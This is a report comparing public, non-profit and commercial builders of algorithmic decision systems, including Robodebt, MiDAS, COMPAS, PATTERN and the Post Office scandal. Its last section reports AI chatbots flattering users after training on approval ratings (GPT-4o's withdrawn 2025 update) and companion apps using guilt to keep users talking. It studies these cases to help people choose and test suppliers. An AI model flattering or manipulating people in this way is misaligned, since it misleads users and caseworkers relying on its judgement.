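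Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. This is some evidence for in-house provision, since a team that builds a model already has the data and skills to test it. However, hospitals with higher profit margins were also more likely to test, and a hospital needs money and specialists to build a model. If a small hospital with neither were told to build its own, it might produce a worse model and still not test it.

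Published results also make commercial tools look worse because outside researchers are more likely to test a model that hundreds of hospitals use than one that a single hospital wrote for itself. If an in-house model fails, the hospital may switch it off without reporting the failure. Kaiser's success is therefore not a fair sample of what non-profit builders produce, and Epic's first model is not a fair sample of what companies sell.

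Comparing different builders' tools on the same patients avoids much of this problem. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) did this using about 363,000 patient encounters at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. eCART, a commercial tool, predicted deterioration best, with an AUC of 0.895. Epic's deterioration index, also commercial, scored 0.808, below the 0.831 of NEWS2, a simple points system that the Royal College of Physicians, a British charity, publishes for free and the National Health Service has adopted. Edelson runs the company that sells eCART, so its lead needs independent confirmation. But she had no similar stake in whether NEWS2 beat Epic's index, and that result suggests that a hospital could pay for a commercial tool that is less accurate than a free one.

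In these examples, independent testing explains more than the type of builder does. Companies made both the best and some of the worst tools, and examinations by outsiders revealed the faults in Optum's score and the VA's model. Testing also gives a supplier a reason to improve, as Epic probably had after 2021. But a supplier's motives affect how easily anyone can test its product. Epic gained from secrecy and paid for adoption, and UnitedHealth fought requests for documents about nH Predict. A company with a good product also has a reason to welcome a fair test, so the director should be able to learn something from how a company responds to a request for one.

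## Comparing suppliers' records in welfare

Benefit agencies seldom find out whether someone they refused was entitled to the money, whereas hospitals usually learn whether a prediction was right. Errors in welfare systems mostly come to light through lawsuits, audits and journalism, so the systems with a public record are mostly the ones that went badly wrong, and their records can't show whether public or commercial systems fail more often. They can show whether serious failures still happen when nobody makes a profit. The Australian government designed and ran the Robodebt scheme itself, and it was one of the worst failures on record.

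Most of these systems are simpler than modern AI. Robodebt did arithmetic, and the systems that decide who gets Medicaid mostly apply written rules. They are still useful comparisons for the director because they made the same kind of decision about similar people, and an error in one system affected thousands of people at once.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that no debt existed. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies by hand.

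Suppose a student has no income and receives benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then works for the other 13, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. The student was entitled to every payment, so the true debt is zero. But the tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights without work. On that basis the department overpaid the student by

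0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 a fortnight

and the false debt is 13 × 425 = A$5,525. If the student had really earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. It went wrong for people whose earnings varied, which describes many people who move on and off benefits. The author of an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry singled out students in The Conversation, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

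Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide.

Ministers had announced Robodebt as a savings measure and the money went to the federal budget, so no company's profit explains the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also criticised how far public servants had gone to please ministers who wanted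 savings.

Public accountability worked, but slowly. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department accepted those losses but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. The next year the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

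The inquiry then uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average, as part of a A$548.5 million settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the cancelled debts, which nobody owed. Even without them, the government had to refund what it had wrongly recovered and pay about A$660 million on top. In September, Parliament passed a bill, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), intended to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

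### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model learned from past cases, and for several years one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how officials had to review high-scoring applications without knowing why the scores were high.

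The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error, which made the consequences of a check far worse. For example, a parent who had received €15,000 but couldn't prove they had paid their own €300 contribution might have to repay all €15,000. This affected tens of thousands of families, many of them with immigrant backgrounds, and many fell deep into debt.

The model affected who came under suspicion, and the repayment rule determined how much they lost. An unbiased model would have spread the repayment demands more evenly, but each would have been just as ruinous. A commercial supplier or a team of caseworkers would have had the same problem if given the same instructions.

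The motive was partly financial. After benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs became a scandal in 2013, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. Amnesty found that the tax authority's anti-fraud work was expected to recover at least what it cost. Such a target gives even investigators on fixed salaries a reason to doubt honest parents. Other factors probably contributed too. Officials were quicker to suspect people of foreign origin, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 condemned the politicians, the tax authority and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

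The Netherlands had another public system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records from several agencies to look for people likely to be committing benefit or tax fraud. Local authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government wouldn't disclose the risk model, partly because it feared that people would learn how to evade it, so the judges couldn't check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

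SyRI is weaker evidence about wrongful denials than the childcare scandal, because the court ruled on privacy and didn't find that particular people had lost money. But it shows that public ownership doesn't guarantee openness. The Dutch government kept SyRI secret to catch fraud, and outsiders had as much difficulty testing it as they had testing Epic's sepsis model, which the company kept secret to protect its business.

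### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency ran MiDAS, a system that the state had hired FAST Enterprises and other contractors to build. MiDAS went live in October 2013 and took over much of the work of the agency's fraud investigators, searching for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Claimants who later sued said that it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which is the same mistake Robodebt made, on a smaller scale.

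When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human review. Michigan charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment, so someone wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state collected the money by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

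About 40,000 people were accused of fraud. In 2015, after claimants sued in federal court, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and overturned 93% of them. In 2022 the agency agreed to pay $20 million to settle another case.

The contractors share the blame if their software misread the data. But the penalties went into a state fund, which grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million in about five years. The state also decided how large the penalties were, how long claimants had to reply and whether a person had to check the result. A non-profit contractor given the same instructions could have built the same system.

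### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana went further and outsourced much of the work. In 2006 it signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise how it processed applications for Medicaid, food stamps and cash assistance. Call centres and scanned documents replaced many face-to-face meetings with caseworkers. State employees still made the final decision on eligibility, but they depended on files that IBM and its subcontractors assembled.

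Applicants waited on hold, the system lost their documents, and many then received a refusal for "failure to cooperate". In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that Indiana denied about a million applications in the programme's first three years, 54% more than in the previous three. Some of the increase may reflect the recession, which led more people to apply, including more who didn't qualify. The total also includes correct refusals.

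The state wanted a cheaper system and fewer fraudulent claims, and IBM could increase its margin by spending less on each case. Closing a file over a missing document was also a quick way to meet a deadline. These incentives resemble the fixed-price problem in Hart and colleagues' model.

The governor cancelled the contract in October 2009, less than three years after signing it, and the state and IBM sued each other. The first trial judge sided with IBM in 2012 but thought neither party deserved to win, because misguided government policy and corporate ambition had both contributed to the failure. Indiana's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. After further hearings, IBM owed about $78 million, which went to the state rather than to the people who had wrongly lost food stamps or medical care.

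One advantage of a commercial supplier, as Indiana's case shows, is that a government can dismiss it and blame it. To cancel Robodebt, ministers had to admit their own mistake, and they took more than four years to do it.

### Deloitte's Medicaid eligibility systems

Michigan's experience with Deloitte, a consulting firm, suggests that dismissing a supplier can be difficult. At least 25 US states have hired Deloitte to build or run systems that control access to benefits such as Medicaid, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a story by KFF Health News. Since 2006, Michigan has signed contracts with the firm worth about $768 million. In 2010 the state's auditors found that Deloitte had not passed on enough knowledge for Michigan to run the system alone, which added $50 million to a contract of about $70 million. Michigan says it can now run the system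 independently, but the latest contract lasts until 2030.

One of the people affected was Marie Noon, a disabled woman who applied for Medicaid in August 2025. Michigan should have counted only half of her earnings, but the system apparently didn't recognise that she was disabled, so it counted all of them and found that she earned too much. She paid for her medicines herself until the state reversed its decision in January. Other disabled people in Michigan and Texas ended up in limited programmes that cover services such as contraception or cancer screening, but not the care they needed.

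Individual cases like these can't show how common the errors are. Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem. In January 2025 the state changed its system to check every other kind of coverage before putting someone in the limited programme, but it denies that it was correcting an error. The evidence from other states is stronger. According to KFF Health News, federal auditors reported that errors in Texas's eligibility system had removed about 100,000 eligible people. In a case about Tennessee's Deloitte-built system, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had broken federal law and violated the Constitution.

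Some faults also recur in more than one state. The research and advocacy group Upturn (2024) documented similar problems with coverage after childbirth in Texas and Florida, and with disabled people's eligibility in Tennessee and Michigan. A supplier to many states could find a fault once and repair it everywhere, which is one of the best arguments for buying from a large company. If Deloitte waits for each state to notice the fault and request a repair, its customers lose much of that benefit.

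It is hard to establish who is responsible. Deloitte stresses that the states own the systems and decide how they work. The claimants in Tennessee sued the state, not Deloitte. So the company that wrote the software may never have to defend it in court, and a state that loses a case may still need that company to change it.

In October 2025, senators asked Deloitte whether any of its contracts linked payment to the number of people removed from Medicaid, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Senators question Deloitte, other contractors over Medicaid eligibility systems* reports. They sent similar letters to three other companies. Deloitte replied that its payments don't depend on removals, and Conduent said that its pay generally falls when enrolment does. If Conduent is right, it loses money when it wrongly removes people. But none of the companies handed over the contracts, according to EconoTimes'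 *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026), so outsiders can't confirm either statement.

Even without any reward for denials, Deloitte could still profit from carelessness by saving on testing or charging for repairs. In their interim report of October 2026, three of the senators recommended that contractors repair faults at no extra cost to the states, publish their errors every quarter and pay penalties when a system failure wrongly ends someone's coverage. No rule yet requires any of these measures.

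States also have limited reason to bargain hard, because the federal government pays up to 90% of the cost of developing these systems. If a new system costs an extra $10 million, the state may pay only $1 million of it. Suppliers will soon have more work, because most states must start checking by 1 January 2027 whether many adults on Medicaid meet a new work requirement. The companies that maintain the systems earn money from the changes even if the new checks remove eligible people from Medicaid.

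Liss and Pradhan (2026) note in *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* that a handful of states operate their own eligibility systems. Independent reviewers could test ownership more fairly by taking a random sample of refusals from those states and from states that use contractors, and counting how many were wrong. The rules and populations differ between states, so the comparison would need some care, but it would reveal more than another collection of the worst cases.

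### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed closer examination, and tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare scandal. The city hoped to wrongly investigate fewer people and prevent mistaken payments. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the model.

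The developers used a model that lets people see how each input affects the score. They left out nationality, gender and age, and had outsiders examine their work. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates also reviewed the plan, and many of its members opposed it. The model could only refer an application to a caseworker, not refuse it.

In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality had been left out. This was probably because other inputs, such as a person's history of addresses or benefits, carried some of the same information. After the developers gave different weights to the training cases, the gap almost disappeared on old data. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreign nationals, and women more often than men.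 It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

Amsterdam stopped the project that November, after spending about €500,000. This is the best example of careful public provision among these cases. A company in the same position would have had to tell its customer that the product didn't work, and would have lost the contract. The city lost its investment but could go back to its existing process.

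It's hard to know how many other public bodies would do the same. The childcare scandal had brought down the national government two years before, so city politicians had good reason to fear a biased fraud model. The pilot was also small, and the city hadn't yet dismissed the staff who did the work without it. A team that had promised large savings might have asked for another year to adjust the weights.

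### Savings targets as the public counterpart of profit

A savings target can tempt a public body much as profit tempts a company. Both reward whoever runs the system for paying out less, and the reward is the same when a refusal is wrong, unless someone notices the error. On this view, profit is one form of a wider incentive, though the cases support this to different degrees.

| System | Who ran it | Who gained from wrongful decisions | How well pressure to save explains the errors |
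| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Federal department | Federal budget | Very well |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax authority | National budget | Partly, alongside prejudice and a harsh rule |
| MiDAS | State agency, with contractors' software | State penalty fund | Well |
| Indiana | IBM and the state | Both, through lower costs | Partly, alongside a rushed redesign |
| Medicaid eligibility | Deloitte and the states | States spend less; Deloitte's gain is unclear | Unclear, since complexity and poor testing could also explain them |
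| Smart Check | City | Nobody | It doesn't, since the city stopped |

The main rival explanation is incompetence, since large computer projects often go wrong and benefit rules keep changing. The two explanations predict different errors. Incompetence should also lead to payments to people who don't qualify, while pressure to save should produce mostly wrongful denials, or at least leave those uncorrected for longer. Robodebt fits the second pattern, because its purpose was to find overpayments and it continued for years after tribunals began to reject its method. Testing the Deloitte systems this way would require data on both kinds of error, but the known cases come mainly from lawyers and advocates for people who have lost coverage.

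Pressure to save money also differs from the profit motive. Public servants can't keep the money they save, so they may have less to gain from each wrongful denial than a company with a savings-share contract. But a government, unlike a supplier, can set a quadruple penalty, take the money from someone's wages, and decide whether to follow a tribunal's ruling in later cases. A public system with a savings target can therefore do more damage than a company with the same motive, even if each official is less tempted.

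In Hart and colleagues' model, public managers gain little from cutting costs, which protects claimants. Robodebt shows how that protection can fail. Once ministers have counted the savings in a budget, everyone below them stands to gain by delivering the money, or at least to lose by reporting that the method is wrong.

So the director should examine the in-house offer as closely as the company's payment clause. If the ministry's budget already assumes that the software will save $20 million next year, the agency's own team will find it hard to report that half of those savings come from people who were entitled to the money. The foundation could face the same pressure if the agency chose it, and none of these cases shows how a non-profit supplier would respond.

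## Comparing suppliers' records in policing and courts

Keeping someone in custody costs a government money, so savings targets explain mistakes in the justice system less well than they do in welfare. Fear of blame probably explains more, because a person released by mistake may harm someone, while nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have behaved well outside. Companies and public bodies that build risk scores for courts both have to satisfy officials who have this fear.

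Risk scores allow the closest comparison between types of supplier, because a company, a foundation and the US government have each produced one that mainly predicts whether police will arrest a person again.

### COMPAS and its secret formula

COMPAS comes from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. US courts had used it on more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The company treats the formula as a trade secret.

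In Wisconsin, COMPAS rated Eric Loomis as high risk, and a judge sentenced him to six years. He appealed, arguing that a court couldn't fairly rely on a method he couldn't examine. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that in *State v. Loomis* the state's Supreme Court ruled against him, on the ground that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but urged caution in using the software. So a defendant may be able to check the answers used in the score, but not how much each answer counted or whether the software added them up correctly.

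ProPublica journalists tested COMPAS without access to its formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had about the same overall error rate for Black and white defendants. But it wrongly predicted reoffending twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, according to Privacy International's summary, *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

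Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same risk whatever a person's race, and that COMPAS passed this test. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also disputed the charge of bias.

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Suppose police later rearrest 70% of the defendants a score rates high and 25% of those it rates low, whatever their race. If the score rates 600 of 1,000 Black defendants high, 180 of them are not rearrested, and neither are 300 of the 400 rated low. So 180 of the 480 who are not rearrested, or 38%, were rated high. If the score rates 400 of 1,000 white defendants high, the same calculation gives 120 of 570, or 21%. When rearrest rates differ between racial groups, only a perfect score could satisfy both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's.

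In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had also made an error in processing its data. The error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the comparison of false alarms by race. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had published its data.

Another criticism is that COMPAS adds little. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth found that untrained people in an online survey predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did, and so did a formula with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions. The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the researchers had wrongly described the score as using 137 inputs, when most of those items measure a person's needs and don't affect the score. The correction is reasonable, but the company doesn't let outsiders see the formula.

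Lin and co-authors (2020) repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms beat people on other data, especially when people weren't told after each guess whether they were right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, which is a reason for courts to use a formula, but not to accept a secret one. If two facts predict about as well as COMPAS, secrecy may protect the company's sales more than any special accuracy, since a court that saw the formula might write its own.

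### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps judges decide whether to demand cash bail before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop it, and dozens of US jurisdictions use it. The PSA's nine inputs are age and eight facts about criminal history, and their weights are public. It rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

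Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court commissioners, who decide on bail there, saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA changed decisions modestly. When a person scored 5 for new crime, commissioners waived cash bail in 45% of cases if they saw the score and 58% if they didn't. But new crime followed in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

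Griffin and colleagues think the PSA probably separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County. They also estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that estimate is right, no risk score could have helped much, whoever built it.

Courts can't normally count their unnecessary bail demands, because they never see how the people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment makes a comparison possible, because each half of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well without bail. If commissioners who see the score waive bail for 20 fewer of these people, they must have demanded it from about 20 more. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the PSA didn't significantly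 improve the accuracy of decisions. If the court had always followed the PSA's recommendations, it would have made more unnecessary bail demands, particularly of non-white people.

The PSA had a different effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial there with 9,855 cases. Judges who didn't see the PSA demanded cash bail when it recommended release in 53% of cases, compared with 46% for judges who saw it. So the PSA was harsher than the commissioners in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. A buyer can't assume that a published score will have the same effect locally as elsewhere.

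The foundation Arnold Ventures partly funded the Utah study, even though the results could have embarrassed it. This showed the kind of purpose that the director should look for in a non-profit supplier. A company could also fund such a study, but a disappointing result might reduce its sales.

### PATTERN

PATTERN is the US Justice Department's risk score for federal prisoners. Congress required it in the First Step Act of 2018, along with annual public reviews. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved courses and activities, and those who stay in the lower risk categories earn 5 more. The department gains no income from keeping people in prison longer, unlike a private prison operator paid by the day.

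The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) includes the whole scoring guide, so a prisoner can check a score by hand. For example, a 32-year-old man gets 21 points for his age and another 16 if he has 4 to 6 criminal history points, and a high school diploma takes off 2. If he also has a recorded need for drug treatment, which adds no points, but has completed no treatment or courses and has nothing else on his record, he scores 35, which is low risk. If a clerk wrongly entered 7 to 9 history points, he would get 24 points instead of 16. That would raise his total to 43, which is medium risk, and he could lose about 60 days of credit in a year of full participation. With the guide, he can find the mistake and see that completing residential drug treatment would take off 4 points, but he can't do much about the weights,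 such as the 21 points for being 32.

The department still made basic mistakes. It began using PATTERN in January 2020, and a year later the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported discrepancies in how the department had scored and coded the items. GPB's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (2022) reported that 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong category. The department didn't adopt a rebuilt version until April 2022.

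Racial disparities remained in the rebuilt version. The department itself said the rebuilt version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues", according to Michigan Public (2022). The 2024 review covered 40,293 people who had left prison before PATTERN came into use and whose scores were calculated afterwards. Among men who were not rearrested within three years, PATTERN placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the higher-risk categories. ProPublica found about the same twofold gap in COMPAS.

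PATTERN also fails the test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Black men were more than 6 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than white men with the same general score, and the gap had grown since earlier reviews. The score for violent crime erred in the opposite direction, by about 5 points. Some of these differences may arise because the tool counts arrests, which depend partly on whom the police watch. The department is looking into using convictions instead.

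### What openness changed

| | COMPAS | PSA | PATTERN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who produced it | A company | Researchers paid by a foundation | The US Justice Department |
| Scoring rules | Secret | Published | Published |
| Accuracy | 61% of people it expected to reoffend did so within two years | Weak at separating risks in Dane County | 68% of men in the higher categories reoffended within three years |
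| Errors by race | False alarms twice as common for Black defendants | Following it in Dane County would have meant more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white people | False alarms twice as common for Black men |
| Who found the problems | Journalists and academics | University researchers | Official reviewers and journalists |

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the scores because they cover different people and periods. The 61% for COMPAS is also probably too high because of the error Barenstein found. There is no evidence in the figures that publishing the rules made a score more accurate or did any harm.

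Published rules made individual scores easier to challenge. A federal prisoner can show that a clerk's mistake moved him into a higher category, whereas Loomis couldn't find out how COMPAS had calculated his score. But outsiders can't tell from the rules how often scores are wrong. They need scores and later outcomes for thousands of people, which ProPublica used to measure COMPAS's errors without its formula. Similarly, a person refused disability benefits would need the rules to contest the decision, and researchers would need the outcomes to find out whether the software was refusing too many people.

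Openness was also not enough to get faults corrected. The Justice Department has published evidence of PATTERN's racial disparities for years, and the law requires it to reduce them as far as possible, but some have grown. A government can publish a fault and still lack a good way to fix it, or a strong enough reason to try.

### ShotSpotter and AI-drafted police reports

ShotSpotter is a commercial system that uses microphones to detect gunshots and alert the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General, the city's watchdog, examined its alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Of 50,176 alerts, 9.1% led to evidence of a gun crime, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. The rest averaged about 88 a day. At least 1,056 alerts appear to have led directly to officers stopping someone.

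A shooter may leave and take the casings, so an alert that leads to no evidence may still be correct. The figures therefore measure the system's usefulness better than its accuracy. But the city pays for wasted call-outs, and the rest of the burden falls on the people whom officers stop, so the company has little financial reason to send fewer alerts. Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes* notes that Chicago had extended the three-year, $33 million contract before the watchdog reported. The watchdog used records that the city already held, so officials could have checked them before extending the contract.

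AI-drafted police reports are newer, and there is little evidence yet on whether they lead to wrongful arrests. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, uses body-camera audio to write a first draft, which an officer then edits. According to EFF, an Axon product manager said the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for customers. If an officer's testimony later contradicts the report, the officer can blame the AI, and a defence lawyer will struggle to prove otherwise without the original draft.

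Axon seems to have given its customers what they wanted, to the disadvantage of defendants. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, went further and switched off settings that disclosed the use of AI, although Axon recommends disclosure, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. Some police chiefs didn't know which reports AI had drafted. A police department that built its own tool would have the same reasons to avoid keeping drafts.

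Since January 2026, California police have had to disclose when AI drafted a report, and an officer has to verify it, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*. Police must also keep every draft for as long as they keep the final report, and the software must record who made changes, according to LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Utah passed a law on AI-drafted reports before California did.

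### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The British Post Office scandal involved accounting software, not AI, but it is relevant because the private supplier and the state-owned prosecutor both had reasons to deny the software's errors.

Sub-postmasters ran local Post Office branches and were responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Fujitsu's Horizon software sometimes showed losses that didn't exist. The government-owned Post Office demanded the money from sub-postmasters and prosecuted many of them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded in July 2025 that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that a later version, Horizon Online, could show false losses. In *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen counts more than 700 sub-postmasters seeking justice.

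Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence in the prosecutions, although it didn't bring them, according to BTW Media's *Fujitsu, Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*. So accused sub-postmasters had to dispute figures with little access to the records that could have cleared them. Their position was worse than Loomis's because Fujitsu's software supplied the main evidence that a crime had happened.

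Fujitsu had a contract and a reputation to protect, and the Post Office stood to lose the money it was recovering and the convictions it had won. Admitting a fault early might have cost them a repair and some refunds. After hundreds of prosecutions, it would invite claims from everyone they had accused, so the incentive to deny errors grew with each case. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that 9,100 people have so far been paid more than £1.2 billion in compensation. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the company was losing government business because of public anger, but this happened long after the convictions.

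Public ownership of the Post Office didn't protect the sub-postmasters, and public ownership of the software might not have either, because the Post Office would still have had convictions to defend. A benefits agency that had refused thousands of claims could also have past decisions to defend, whether it bought its software or wrote it. It would do better to give an independent assessor access to the system's records before the first refusal, when neither the agency nor its supplier has mistakes to defend.

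## General-purpose models: commercial, non-profit and public developers compared

The systems compared so far each do one job. A company bidding for the disability-claims contract today would probably start with a general-purpose model trained by someone else, then add the benefit rules and a link to the agency's records. The agency would then depend on both the company it has a contract with and the model's developer, which trained the model with other customers in mind and may never have heard of the agency.

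A developer's training choices can affect claimants, for example by making a model flatter its users. If a caseworker types that a claimant seems fit for work, a model trained to give answers that users like is more likely to agree, and it might equally agree with a colleague who typed the opposite. The agency can test for this by submitting 500 old claims twice, once with a comment favouring approval and once with a comment favouring refusal. If the recommendation changes in 40 of them, the caseworker's first impression is deciding the recommendation in 8% of claims. The company could run this test cheaply, but it might struggle to fix the fault if only the developer can retrain the model.

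### Training on users' approval

Developers improve chatbots partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. People like to be agreed with, so this can teach a model to flatter them. OpenAI described an example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The added reward weakened the training that had limited flattery. Users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

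Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that the problem went well beyond one update. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were in the right. Participants still rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that removes flattery may therefore lose customers, which supports Schneier and Sanders's complaint.

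However, all 11 models came from companies, so the study can't show that public developers' models flatter less. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, also trains its Olmo models on preferences, although it uses prepared pairs of better and worse answers instead of ratings from millions of customers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the models' scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which another AI model judges which of two answers is better. Researchers who want a high ranking on such tests also have a reason to build models that produce answers the judge prefers. A fair comparison would put Cheng and colleagues' questions to public and commercial models of similar ability.

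### Time spent and advertising

A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription loses a little money on every extra message, because each answer uses computing power. Adverts can reverse the incentive to keep conversations short, since longer ones leave room for more adverts. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers wouldn't influence answers, that it wouldn't optimise for time spent in the product, and that it would keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as health. Anthropic responded in February by promising to keep Claude free of adverts.

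Amazon's history is a reason to watch whether such promises last. As O'Reilly (2024) recounts in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, shoppers had learned to trust Amazon's top search results and kept clicking there after Amazon began selling those places. The most-clicked adverts were for products that cost 17% more on average and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. At the end of 2023, Amazon's advertising revenue was growing by 27% a year and its online sales by 9%. Amazon says that it labels its adverts clearly and that the research relies on limited data. The parallel is also imperfect. Patients can't compare medical answers as easily as shoppers can compare products, so similar behaviour by a chatbot company might go unnoticed for longer.

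Some companies have already designed chatbots to hold people's attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or teasing hints that the user would miss something. Evidence on ordinary chatbots is weaker. In a four-week experiment with 981 participants by MIT and OpenAI researchers in 2025, those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

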